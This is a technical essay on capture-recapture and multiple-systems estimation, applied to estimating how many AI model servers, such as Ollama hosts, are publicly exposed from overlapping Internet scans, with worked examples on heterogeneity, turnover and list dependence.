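|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 servers, all with probability 0.5 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 2,000 servers, two groups together | 250 | 500 | 1,250 |
| – 1,471 with probability 0.1 | 15 | 265 | 1,191 |
| – 529 with probability 0.667 | 235 | 235 | 59 |

Chao's bound for two scans is 250 missed servers, which is correct for the smaller population and 1,000 too low for the larger one. No statistical test on the two scans can distinguish the populations, because both have the same expected counts. These counts also fit populations larger than 2,000, such as one of 10,000 in which 93.4 per cent of servers have a capture probability of 0.01 and the rest have about 0.61.

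Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that this is a general problem. Reasonable models of unequal capture can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample may not help an analyst choose between these models.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini give a simple way to check such examples in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*. With *T* scans, the expected counts depend only on *N* multiplied by the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᵀ. The averages of *p* and *p*² are 0.5 and 0.25 in the population of 1,000, and 0.25 and 0.125 in the population of 2,000. Both averages halve while the population doubles, so the expected counts stay the same.

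A third scan would separate these two populations, since the number of servers seen in all three scans should be 125 in the smaller one and 158 in the larger. But other pairs of populations would still produce matching results. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six capture occasions in which every animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Two different spreads of capture probabilities predict identical data, but one implies 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15.

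The gap is much wider in another of Link's examples, which compares two smooth curves for the spread of capture probabilities, a beta distribution and a logit-normal distribution. Over five occasions, both predict that about 38 per cent of the captured animals are caught once, 23 per cent twice, and so on, with differences too small to detect except in vast samples. But for every 100 animals caught, the beta curve implies 156 uncaught and the logit-normal curve implies 83. An analyst who fits only one of the curves will see no sign that the other would give a very different estimate, even if the fit is good.

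Holzmann and colleagues reply that the data determine the population size once the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions. If the population consists of a few groups, each with its own capture probability, the number of scans must be at least twice the number of groups. Two scans are therefore enough for one group, but the two groups in the table need at least four. This result is useful if there is independent evidence for the assumed family. Nobody has such evidence for AI servers, whose capture probability depends on firewalls, electricity bills and home routers.

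Link later wrote that, without strong assumptions, we can learn "essentially nothing" about the number missed from the observed counts. Mao considers this too pessimistic, because the data can support a minimum, though not a maximum. In one of Mao's examples, a study with three capture occasions caught 187 members once, 56 twice and 28 three times. Populations made up of two groups can match these counts exactly with either 209 or 297 members missed. Chao's corrected lower bound on the number missed is 208.

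Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) warn in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* about one way of fitting the model without assuming a family of distributions for the detection probabilities. It produces a single estimate of the share missed, but with more data that estimate approaches the highest lower bound the data can support, which may be well below the true share.

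A minimum can still be useful. Mao imagines a study that has recorded 20,000 injection drug users in Los Angeles and argues that health officials would benefit from knowing there are at least 30,000. A minimum for AI servers would help in the same way, provided the counts of servers seen once and twice are correct.

### Applying the bound to SentinelLABS's counts

About 63,000 of SentinelLABS's 175,108 hosts appeared only once in 7.23 million observations. These figures are enough to calculate sample coverage, which is the chance that the next observation will be of a host already on the list. The Good-Turing formula, which Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) note was first a tool for cryptography, estimates it as

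1 − *f*₁ / (number of observations) = 1 − 63,000 / 7,230,000 = 99.1 per cent

A survey with 99.1 per cent coverage can still miss many hosts, because coverage gives more weight to hosts that appear often. If SentinelLABS repeated its survey under the same conditions, about 63,000 observations should be of hosts that it missed the first time. Those observations could come from 100,000 missed hosts that each appear 0.63 times on average, or from a million that each appear 0.063 times, and coverage would be 99.1 per cent in both cases.

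Chao's bound needs the number of hosts seen exactly twice. SentinelLABS did not publish that number, but the shares it published imply a maximum of roughly 74,000. About 89,000 hosts appeared between 2 and 100 times, and together they accounted for about 1.7 million observations. If more than 74,000 of them had appeared only twice, the rest could not have brought the total to 1.7 million, even with 100 observations each.

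| Hosts seen twice (assumed) | Minimum number missed | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 198,000 | 374,000 |
| 20,000 | 99,000 | 274,000 |
| 40,000 | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| 74,000 | 27,000 | 202,000 |

If the count of hosts seen once is right, even the most favourable value implies at least 27,000 missed hosts. Like the 175,108, these totals cover all 293 days rather than any one day.

Random error would be small. Chao's formula for the variance of the estimate is

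*f*₂ × (*q*⁴/4 + *q*³ + *q*²/2), where *q* = *f*₁ / *f*₂

With 20,000 hosts seen twice, the standard error is about 1,100, and a conventional 95 per cent interval for the number missed runs from roughly 97,000 to 101,000. Like the intervals for the two-scan formula, it does not account for matching errors.

### Too many hosts seen once

Address churn can make one server look like many hosts, each seen only once. If the scans ran once a day, a home server with a new address every day could appear in the data as 293 different hosts. 215 such servers would account for all 63,000 hosts seen once.

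Because the formula squares *f*₁, a little churn has a large effect. Suppose 34 of these home servers produced about 10,000 of the 63,000 hosts seen once, and 20,000 hosts appeared twice. The lower bound on the number of missed hosts would be 63,000² / 40,000, or about 99,000. Without the 10,000 false hosts, it would be 53,000² / 40,000, or about 70,000. The 34 servers would therefore add about 29,000 to the bound, even though the scans never missed any of them.

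A server that changes address only every two days adds to the number of hosts seen twice, which lowers the bound. If the address changes once a week and the server is always on, each address may appear seven times and affect neither the number of hosts seen once nor the number seen twice. An analyst would therefore need to know how often home Internet providers reassign addresses to tell whether the bound is too high or too low.

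Biologists have a similar problem when they identify animals from DNA, since a laboratory error can make a known animal look like a new one. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) reports evidence of such errors in a study of black bears in Michigan and includes misidentification in its model. The equivalent for servers would be a model of how often one machine appears under a new address.

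Some members may also become impossible to capture after their first capture. This creates an excess of members seen exactly once, called one-inflation. *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, by Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, includes an example from Dutch police data on domestic violence, where some offenders may stop after their first contact with the police. An operator who closes the port after noticing a scan would have the same effect on server data.

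Their solution is to leave *f*₁ out. The argument behind Chao's bound also applies one step higher, where it gives 3*f*₃ / *f*₂ ≥ 2*f*₂ / *f*₁, with *f*₃ the number of members seen three times. Without one-inflation, *f*₁ must therefore be at least 2*f*₂² / (3*f*₃). Putting this minimum into Chao's formula in place of the observed *f*₁ gives

*f*₀ ≥ 2*f*₂³ / (9*f*₃²)

Böhning and colleagues tested the new formula on 500 simulated members with an average of one sighting each, to which they added 500 members seen exactly once. Chao's formula estimated that 2,434 members were never seen, while the new formula gave the true number, 186. In the Dutch data, the police had identified 17,662 offenders. A version of Chao's formula estimated that another 117,577 were unidentified, and the corresponding new formula estimated 48,527.

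The difference could be even larger for SentinelLABS's hosts. If 20,000 hosts appeared twice and 12,000 appeared three times, the new formula would give a minimum of about 12,000 missed hosts instead of 99,000.

Böhning and colleagues look for one-inflation by plotting ratios such as 2*f*₂/*f*₁, 3*f*₃/*f*₂ and 4*f*₄/*f*₃. These are roughly equal if all members are equally easy to find, and they rise if some are harder to find than others. If 2*f*₂/*f*₁ is far below the line that the other ratios follow, there may be too many members seen once. SentinelLABS could make this check possible by publishing how many hosts it saw once, twice, and so on up to five or six times.

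But the plot cannot show where the extra hosts came from. A million servers that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning up during the survey would add about 500 hosts seen once and almost none seen twice. A few servers with changing addresses could add the same 500. The new formula gives a valid minimum in both cases, although in the first it would miss nearly all of the million. Chao's original formula is safe only if the analyst has other evidence that churn is rare, for example from tracking a sample of servers that can be recognised without their addresses.

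### Servers with no chance of capture

Structural zeros, such as laptops that keep Ollama's local-only setting, add nothing to any of these counts. Holzmann and colleagues show formally that adding any proportion of members with zero capture probability does not change the expected pattern among the observed members.

Link notes that analysts usually respond that they estimate only the observable part of the population. This deals with the laptops, but not with a home computer exposed for an hour a month. That computer is observable because its chance of capture is above zero, but a survey may contain almost no information about computers like it.

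In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) therefore suggest estimating only the number of members whose capture probability is above a chosen threshold. In their simulations, this gave smaller errors than estimating the whole population, even when they measured the error against the size of the whole population. A survey of AI servers could, for instance, estimate how many have at least a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a single scan. That would cover most servers that strangers could use regularly but leave out many home computers that are online only occasionally.

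## Servers that appear and vanish between scans

All the estimates so far assume that the same servers exist throughout the scans. If some shut down between scans and the analyst treats them as servers that the second scan missed, the estimate is too high, sometimes by more than half.

### Two scans of a changing population

Suppose *N*₁ servers are online at the first scan, and a share *s* of them are still online at the second. Ecologists call *s* the survival rate. If *B* new servers arrive in between, the second population is *N*₂ = *s* × *N*₁ + *B*. The first scan finds a share *p*₁ of the servers then online and the second finds a share *p*₂, so on average

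*a* = *p*₁ × *N*₁, *b* = *p*₂ × *N*₂ and *m* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *s* × *N*₁

Only survivors can be in both scans, which is why *m* contains *s*. The two-scan formula then gives

*a* × *b* / *m* = *N*₂ / *s*

The capture probabilities cancel out, so more thorough scans would not reduce the error. If 20,000 servers are online at each scan and 60 per cent of the first set are still online at the second, the estimate is 20,000 / 0.6, or about 33,300. Only 28,000 servers are online for at least one scan (the first 20,000 plus 8,000 arrivals), so the estimate is too high even as a count of all of them.

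The formula still works if the population changes in only one direction. If servers leave and none arrive, *N*₂ is *s* × *N*₁ and the estimate is *N*₁, the number at the first scan. If servers arrive and none leave, *s* is 1 and the estimate is *N*₂, the number at the second. But in the departures-only case, marked and unmarked birds must also die at the same average rate, according to *Remarks on the Use of Mark-Recapture Methodology in Estimating Avian Population Size* (Nichols, Noon and colleagues, 1981). Servers may not meet the equivalent condition, since a rented cloud server is easier to find than a home computer and probably stays online longer.

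Servers can also leave and come back. Kendall (1999), in *Robustness of closed capture-recapture methods to violations of the closure assumption*, found that completely random movement in and out of the study area makes closed-population estimates less precise but does not bias them. If 33,333 computers are each online 60 per cent of the time, at random, about 20,000 are online at each scan and 12,000 at both, as in the steady population above. The estimate is again about 33,300, but here it is correct. Two scans are not enough to tell these cases apart, because only later scans can show whether the missing servers return.

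Real computers probably fall in between, since one that is online today is more likely than average to be online tomorrow. Kendall found that this kind of movement, called Markovian, biases the estimate. If 80 per cent of the computers online at the first scan are still online at the second, the estimate for the same 33,333 computers is 20,000 / 0.8 = 25,000, which is too low.

Statistical tests for closure have limited use. Pollock (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Models*, warns that they often miss real changes and struggle to distinguish an open population from unequal capture. *A closure test for time-specific capture-recapture data* (1999) presents a later test whose components help identify what kind of change occurred. This test is most sensitive to permanent departures. Internet scans have large enough samples to detect small changes, but the tests can still confuse unequal capture with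 an open population.

### Estimating arrivals and departures

The alternative is to include arrivals and departures in the model. Jolly and Seber independently published the standard method in 1965. It requires at least three scans. It assumes that all servers online at a given scan are equally likely to be captured and equally likely to still be online at the next scan, and that servers that leave never return.

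A run of misses at the end of a server's capture history suggests that the server has gone permanently. *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) gives the example of an animal caught in four of the first five sessions and in none of the next ten, which has probably died. If 60 per cent of servers survive from one scan to the next and each scan finds half of the surviving servers, a server that is found in one scan and missed in the next has a 57 per cent chance of having gone permanently. The chance rises to 85 per cent after two consecutive misses and 95 per cent after three.

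The Jolly-Seber method uses four counts for each scan *i*:

- *n*ᵢ, the servers that the scan finds
- *m*ᵢ, those among them that an earlier scan had already found
- *r*ᵢ, those among the *n*ᵢ that a later scan finds again
- *z*ᵢ, the servers that this scan misses but that both an earlier and a later scan find

The analyst first estimates *M*ᵢ, the number of already known servers that are online at scan *i*. The scan finds *m*ᵢ of these and misses the other *M*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ. Later scans should find the same share of the missed servers as of the servers just found, so *z*ᵢ / (*M*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) should be close to *r*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ. This gives

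*M*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ × *z*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ

Known servers should also make up the same share of the scan as of the whole population, which gives the population size:

*N*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ

Just after scan *i* there are *M*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ known servers. Survival is the share of these still online at the next scan, and arrivals are whatever survival cannot account for:

*s*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₊₁ / (*M*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ) and *B*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ × *N*ᵢ

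Four monthly scans of the steady population of 20,000, each finding half of the servers online, would on average produce these counts for the second and third scans:

| | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found (*n*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Already known (*m*) | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| Found again later (*r*) | 3,900 | 3,000 |
| Missed, but found before and after (*z*) | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Estimated known servers online (*M*) | 6,000 | 7,800 |
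| Estimated servers online (*N*) | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The survival rate from scan 2 to scan 3 is 7,800 / 13,000, or 60 per cent, and the number of arrivals is 20,000 − 12,000 = 8,000. These figures are all correct, but the two-scan formula applied to scans 2 and 3 would give a population of 33,300 servers.

The first and last scans have no population estimates of their own. A server found in scan 3 has a 30 per cent chance of being found in scan 4. That could mean a 60 per cent chance of staying online and a 50 per cent chance of being detected if it does, or 90 per cent and 33 per cent. Sightings in later scans separate these two probabilities earlier in the series, but no scan follows scan 4. Similarly, a server first found in scan 2 may have been online but missed in scan 1, or may have arrived afterwards. In a six-session example in Montana State University's *Estimating abundance & recruitment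 with mark-recapture methods*, only the middle four sessions have population estimates, and only three of the five intervals between sessions have estimates of arrivals.

One solution is to assume that capture probability or survival stays constant, which Pollock reports can also make the estimates much more precise. Constant capture probability is a more reasonable assumption for a scanner that sends the same probes from the same locations every month than for traps whose catch depends on the weather. But the assumption fails if a growing number of networks block the scanner. If operators block the scanner after noticing a first scan, the ordinary Jolly-Seber estimate is also too high, like the two-scan estimate, according to Nichols, Hines and Pollock's *Effects of Permanent Trap Response in Capture Probability*.

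### Online today or online at any time

Schwarz and Arnason rewrote the Jolly-Seber model in 1996 around a superpopulation, which consists of every member that was present for at least one survey. Each member has its first chance of capture at one of the surveys, and the model estimates the share that enters at each. If *N*ₛ is the superpopulation and *e*ᵢ is the share entering at survey *i*, the expected numbers present are

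*N*₁ = *N*ₛ × *e*₁ and *N*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ × *N*ᵢ + *N*ₛ × *e*ᵢ₊₁

In the four-scan example, the superpopulation is 20,000 + 3 × 8,000 = 44,000 servers. About 45 per cent enter at the first scan and 18 per cent at each of the others. Twelve monthly scans would bring the superpopulation to 108,000, although only 20,000 servers would be online on any day. In a study of spawning fish that Montana State University uses as an example, the superpopulation was 332 males, of which about 117 were present at the first sampling.

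Fewster points out that the superpopulation depends on the survey dates, because it leaves out animals that are born and die between two surveys. Weekly scans would therefore give a larger superpopulation than monthly scans of the same servers over the same year. The documentation for openCR, a software package for these models, calls the superpopulation "notional".

The number of servers online on a given day shows how much computing power strangers could use at once, while the cumulative number is closer to how many people have exposed a server during the year. Using a cumulative estimate, such as one based on SentinelLABS's 175,108 hosts, as the number online now would overstate it several times over, even if the cumulative estimate were perfect.

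### Why survival is easier to estimate than numbers

Pollock cites simulations in which unequal capture probabilities made the Jolly-Seber population estimate much too low but affected the survival estimate far less.

To reproduce the effect with the same four scans, suppose that half of the 20,000 servers are in the cloud, where each scan finds 90 per cent of them, and half are on home computers, where each scan finds 10 per cent. Survival is 60 per cent for both groups. The Jolly-Seber formulas then estimate a population of about 11,400 at the second scan, which is 43 per cent too low. They estimate survival from the first scan to the second at 56 per cent, close to the true value.

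The population estimate is too low, as the two-scan estimate is, because known servers are mostly easy to find and so make up too much of each scan. The survival estimate uses only known servers, so it does not depend on the servers that no scan has found. According to Nichols and colleagues, a simulation study by Gilbert found that the bias in population size is small if nearly every animal has a capture probability of at least about 0.5. A scan of home computers is unlikely to reach that probability for nearly every server.

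If cloud servers both last longer and turn up in scans more often, the estimated survival rate will mainly reflect cloud servers and be too high for servers as a whole. Very short-lived servers pull the estimate down. If 1,000 of the 10,000 servers in a scan run for only one day and 90 per cent of the others survive to the next scan, overall survival is 81 per cent, which describes neither group. *On the use of the robust design with transient capture-recapture models* (Hines, Kendall and Nichols, 2003) addresses a similar problem in birds by counting as residents those caught at least twice in a season, a set number of days apart.

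A similar split between transient and persistent hosts would make sense for SentinelLABS's data, but the boundary is partly arbitrary. Pollock raises this objection to an earlier model of residents and short-term wanderers, asking how long a wanderer has to stay before it becomes a resident.

### Clusters of scans

Closed-population models can allow for unequal capture to some extent but not for arrivals and departures. The Jolly-Seber model allows for arrivals and departures but handles unequal capture less well. In 1981 Pollock suggested using both on the same data, and he published the idea the following year as the robust design. Researchers sample several times in quick succession, wait long enough for the population to change, and then sample several times again. *The Use of a Robust Capture-Recapture Design in Small Mammal Population Studies*, by Nichols, Pollock and Hines, describes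 a field example with meadow voles, with monthly periods and daily samples within each.

For servers, this could mean three scans within two days, repeated every month. A server with the history 110 001 011 000 turned up in two scans in the first month, one in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth. Montana State University's *The Robust Design* explains how to analyse such data in steps:

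1. Estimate the number of servers online each month with a closed model, using only that month's three scans.
2. Reduce each month to a single hit or miss, here 1 1 1 0, and estimate survival with an open model.
3. Subtract the expected survivors from the next month's estimate to get the number of arrivals.

According to *The 'robust' capture-recapture design allows components of recruitment to be estimated* (1993), the design also gives population size, survival and arrivals for all periods of the study, whereas the Jolly-Seber model leaves gaps at the beginning and end. Each monthly total still depends on what the analyst assumes about hard-to-find servers.

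### Servers that are away for a while

The clusters also help with servers that are temporarily out of reach. Suppose each of three scans in a month finds half of the servers that are online. A server that is online that month then has a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, of turning up at least once. An open model fitted to the monthly hits and misses estimates a different probability, because it treats a server that is temporarily away as present but missed. If that probability is only 52.5 per cent, the share of servers away in a typical month is

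1 − 52.5 / 87.5 = 40 per cent

If the closed model estimates that 12,000 servers are online, and 60% of all servers are online at the time, the total including those temporarily away is 12,000 / 0.6 = 20,000. This calculation is valid only if absence is completely random, meaning that every server has the same chance of being away each month, whether or not it was online the month before.

Kendall, Nichols and Hines (1997), in *Estimating temporary emigration using capture-recapture data with Pollock's robust design*, also developed a Markovian version and tests for choosing between the two. The Markovian model has one probability that a server that is present goes away and another that a server already away stays away. The table tracks 10,000 servers found in January, assuming none leave permanently and the scans find every reachable server. In both columns, 40 per cent of all servers are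 away in the long run.

| | Random absence | Markovian absence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going away | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of staying away | 40% | 70% |
| Found in February | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| – and again in March | 3,600 (60%) | 6,400 (80%) |
| Away in February | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| – and back in March | 2,400 (60%) | 600 (30%) |

Servers missing from the February scan are as likely to turn up in March as those found in February if absence is random, but less likely if absence tends to last.

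Permanent departures make this distinction harder to draw. If 10 per cent of the servers in the random column leave for good each month, 54 per cent of those found in February are found again in March, but only 42 per cent of those missing in February are, because some of them no longer exist. Separating lasting absence from permanent departure therefore takes more months of scans and a model that estimates both together. *On the use of secondary capture-recapture samples to estimate temporary emigration* (Kendall and Nichols, 1995) concludes that the Markovian case needs a full likelihood, fitting one model to all the capture histories at once.

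Even a full likelihood needs extra assumptions. Kendall and Bjorkland (2001), in *Using Open Robust Design Models to Estimate Temporary Emigration from Capture-Recapture Data*, suggest assuming, for example, that the probabilities of going away and of staying away do not change between the last two periods. Researchers also cannot tell how many members stayed away in the second period, because they have not yet identified any that were away in the first. Estimates near the end of a series are especially unreliable, since a server that will return next month looks the same as one that has gone for good. *Non-random temporary emigration and the robust design* recommends dropping the last periods and repeating the analysis to see whether the earlier estimates change.

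In the robust design, a member counts as temporarily away only if it is out of reach for every scan in a cluster, so a home computer that its owner switches off every night may not qualify. If the three scans run at different times of day, the computer will be off for some and on for others, which makes it harder to find. If all three run while it is off, it is away for that month. If every cluster runs at the same hour of the night, when the computer is off, it never appears, and no model of temporary absence can recover it.

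### How far apart to scan

The best spacing between scans depends on how quickly servers come and go, and SentinelLABS's figures allow a rough estimate of this. Its scans found an average of at most about 24,700 hosts a day, and 175,108 different hosts over 293 days. If the daily number was steady and the scans found nearly every host online, about 515 new hosts appeared each day, or 2 per cent of the daily number, and about as many left. True turnover may be lower, because a computer with a new address looks like a new host and some apparent arrivals had been online for weeks before a scan found them.

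The next table applies a 2 per cent daily loss to 20,000 servers, with arrivals replacing all departures.

| Time between two scans | Servers still online | Two-scan estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 20,400 |
| 2 days | 96% | 20,800 |
| 7 days | 87% | 23,000 |
| 30 days | 55% | 36,700 |

The figures for longer gaps are probably too pessimistic, because short-lived servers leave first and those that remain leave more slowly. Even so, a gap of a month seems too long, while a gap of one or two days seems tolerable, with an error of 2 to 4 per cent. Manly, McDonald and Amstrup similarly say that few animal populations are really closed, but that closure can be a reasonable approximation when the changes during a study are small.

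Scans very close together have a different problem, because they find the same computers switched on. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) shows a similar daily cycle in other Internet data, where activity from infected home and office computers rises and falls as their users come online and go offline.

Suppose there are 10,000 cloud servers that are always on and 10,000 home computers that are each on for the same six hours of local time every day. If the home computers are spread evenly across time zones, even a perfect scan finds only 12,500 of the 20,000 servers at a time.

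| Time between two scans | Home computers in both | Two-scan estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,083 | 12,900 |
| 12 hours | 0 | 15,600 |
| 24 hours | 2,500 | 12,500 |

All three estimates are far below 20,000. Scans exactly a day apart do worst, because they find the same home computers both times and the overlap suggests that nothing is missing. Scans 12 hours apart do better but still miss half of the home computers.

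More scans at varied hours would solve this problem. Pollock recommends about ten sampling occasions for short animal studies, with an average capture probability of at least 0.1. A scanner that covers one port in under an hour could run ten scans at five-hour intervals in less than two days. Every computer that is on for six hours a day would be online for at least one scan, and turnover would remain low. Computers that are on for only an hour a day could still be offline for all ten.

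Scanning many ports takes longer, and servers will come and go during each scan. The Jolly-Seber model assumes that each sample takes almost no time, so a slow scan of all 65,535 ports would violate that assumption. Kendall and Bjorkland's version of the robust design allows servers to come and go within a cluster of scans, as long as each arrives and leaves only once per cluster. They developed it for hawksbill turtles in Antigua, which come ashore to nest at different times during a months-long season. But their model still assumes that all turtles within reach on a given night are equally likely to be detected, so it would not correct for the difference between cloud servers and home computers.

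## Combining the lists of several scanning organisations

Ten scans by one organisation will all miss the same servers if networks block the organisation's scanner or its software does not recognise Ollama servers behind a web proxy. Other organisations scan from different places with different software, so their lists may include some of these servers. Estimating the total number of servers from overlapping lists is called multiple systems estimation.

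### Lists in place of repeated scans

Shadowserver, a non-profit, scans the Internet every day and tells network owners about exposed machines. If Shadowserver, Shodan, Censys, FOFA and LeakIX each listed every Ollama server they had detected over the same two days, their lists could replace repeated scans. For Shodan, Censys and LeakIX, in that order, the capture history 101 would mean that Shodan and LeakIX found a server but Censys did not.

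The lists have to come from separate observations. Cisco took its count from Shodan, and SentinelLABS worked with Censys, so Cisco's and Shodan's lists would count as one, and so would SentinelLABS's and Censys's.

Using the same two days also mostly removes the problem of servers arriving and departing, because every organisation had the same servers to find. A server that was online for only three of the 48 hours would be hard for all of them to find, which is another form of heterogeneity. An index that keeps old entries would need to give the date each server last replied.

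### Dependence between two lists

In the earlier two-scan example, 4,000 servers were only on list A, 3,000 were only on list B and 6,000 were on both. Independence implied that 2,000 were on neither. The odds ratio shows how much this number depends on the assumption. Among servers on list A, the odds of being on list B are 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5. Among servers not on A, the odds are 3,000 to the unknown number on neither list. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, so

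number on neither = odds ratio × (A only × B only) / both

| Odds ratio | Meaning | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Servers on A are less likely to be on B | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 | The lists are independent | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | Servers on A are more likely to be on B | 6,000 | 19,000 |

All three totals fit the two lists perfectly, but only one of them falls within the conventional 95 per cent interval of roughly 14,860 to 15,140.

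An odds ratio above 1 is more likely for Internet scanners because they tend to check the same port and look for the same signs in a server's reply, such as the phrase "Ollama is running", which Hou and colleagues used in their FOFA search. The same networks are also likely to block them. If the two lists were independent for all other servers, 4,000 servers in networks that block both scanners would raise the odds ratio from 1 to 3.

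Differences between servers can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example of 5,000 cloud servers and 5,000 home computers, with capture probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the two scans are independent for each server, but the odds ratio for the whole population is about 21.

The odds ratio can be below 1 if the scanners specialise. If one finds 80 per cent of 5,000 American servers and 40 per cent of 5,000 Chinese ones, and the other does the reverse, the odds ratio is about 0.5 and the two-list estimate is 11,250 instead of 10,000. Shadowserver could have a similar effect on a list from the following week if the owners it notifies close their servers. But real scanners would have to differ a great deal by country to outweigh the effect of the ports, signatures and blocked networks they share. A two-list estimate is therefore probably too low if the analyst matches the servers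 correctly.

### Three lists and one empty cell

A third list provides some evidence about the dependence between the other two. This table divides the servers from the same example into those on list C and those not on it.

| On A | On B | On C | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4,000 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,000 |
| Yes | No | No | 2,000 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1,500 |
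| No | Yes | No | 1,500 |
| No | No | Yes | 2,250 |
| No | No | No | ? |

C has 2,250 servers that neither A nor B found, but the two-list estimate, which assumes that A and B are independent, allowed for only 2,000. The three lists together have 15,250 servers, which is already more than the two-list estimate of 15,000.

Among the servers on C, the odds ratio between A and B is 4,000 × 2,250 / (2,000 × 1,500) = 3. If it is also 3 among the servers that are not on C, the empty cell must contain 3 × 2,000 × 1,500 / 2,000 = 4,500 servers, and the total is 19,750.

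The log-linear model puts this reasoning in a general form. It writes the logarithm of the expected number of servers in each cell as a sum:

log(expected number) = *u* + *u*(A) + *u*(B) + *u*(C) + *u*(AB) + *u*(AC) + *u*(BC) + *u*(ABC)

A term applies only to servers that are on all the lists named in its brackets. *u*(A) allows for the size of list A, *u*(AB) for dependence between A and B, and *u*(ABC) for any difference in the A–B odds ratio between servers on C and servers not on C. For servers on no list, only *u* remains, so the number of unseen servers is e to the power *u*.

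The model has eight terms, but the table has only seven known counts. Analysts usually solve this by setting the highest-order interaction, here *u*(ABC), to zero. With *n*₁₁₀ for the number of servers on A and B but not C, and so on, this gives

*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

The estimate for the table is again 4,500 unseen servers. Any two lists may depend on each other, but the dependence must be equally strong among servers that the third list found and servers that it missed. An A–B odds ratio of 6 among the servers that C missed would mean 9,000 unseen servers, and a ratio of 1.5 would mean 2,250.

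The odds ratios are not necessarily equal. The next table considers three independent scans of the 5,000 cloud servers and 5,000 home computers. Each scan has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given cloud server, and only the chance of finding a home computer changes across the table.

| Chance of finding a home computer | Found by at least one scan | Two-list estimate | Three-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
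| 5% | 5,708 | 5,554 | 6,706 |
| 10% | 6,350 | 6,098 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 7,435 | 7,118 | 14,002 |

The true number is 10,000 in every row. The three-list estimate is exactly right in the middle row, but only because 10 per cent and 90 per cent happen to be symmetrical. In the other rows it is wrong by 3,300 or 4,000, in opposite directions. Adding a third list therefore raises the estimate but makes the direction of the error harder to predict. In these rows, the three-list error is never more than about 1,100 larger than the two-list error.

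The table grows quickly as lists are added. Nine lists have 511 known cells, and some will contain few servers or none. A single zero can make the estimated number of unseen servers zero. Analysts therefore often drop some of the interaction terms, which treats certain lists as independent once the others are taken into account. This makes the estimate more stable, but dropping a term that is needed biases it. Without any interaction terms, the estimate for lists A, B and C falls from 19,750 to about 16,400. A test of fit would expose the mistake here, because three lists are enough to test whether they are all independent.

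### The assumption that no test can check

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, separate two kinds of assumption that analysts often mix together. Analysts can test assumptions about the pattern among observed members, such as the assumption that an interaction term can be dropped. They can't test the identifying assumption, which connects the observed members to the unobserved ones, so models that fit equally well can give very different totals, as with unequal capture.

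They illustrate this with four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together contain 4,400 people. Assuming no four-way interaction gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. This assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and the researchers think anyone would find it hard to judge whether it is plausible.

They prefer to assume that two of the lists are independent. The American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch each compiled one of them from interviews with refugees. The lists contain 1,528 and 685 people, with 108 on both, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691. The interval is 8,074 to 11,308. The other two lists do not affect this estimate.

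The reason to treat the two lists as independent is that the organisations interviewed people in similar regions, and neither made an obvious effort to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to the other. But Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of reports of abuses, which could make the people on its list more likely to be on the other. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore recalculated the estimate for several strengths of dependence, shown here as odds ratios.

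| Odds ratio between the two lists | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 |

An odds ratio of about 1.96 would be needed to reach the 16,941 of the conventional model, and they consider such strong dependence unlikely.

It would be difficult to make a similar argument for the independence of two lists of AI servers. Shodan and Censys miss too many of the same servers, whereas a port scan and Intruder's list of domain names would probably overlap too little. Independence would be a safe assumption if one list were a random sample of all the servers, but none of these organisations produces such a sample.

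An analyst could still publish totals for a range of odds ratios, such as 15,000 to 19,000 for ratios between 1 and 3 in the example. The analyst would have to justify the highest ratio in the range with information from outside the lists, since the mixture of cloud servers and home computers had a ratio of 21. If no assumption is defensible, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend against producing an estimate. Disputes over estimates of modern slavery involve similar choices.

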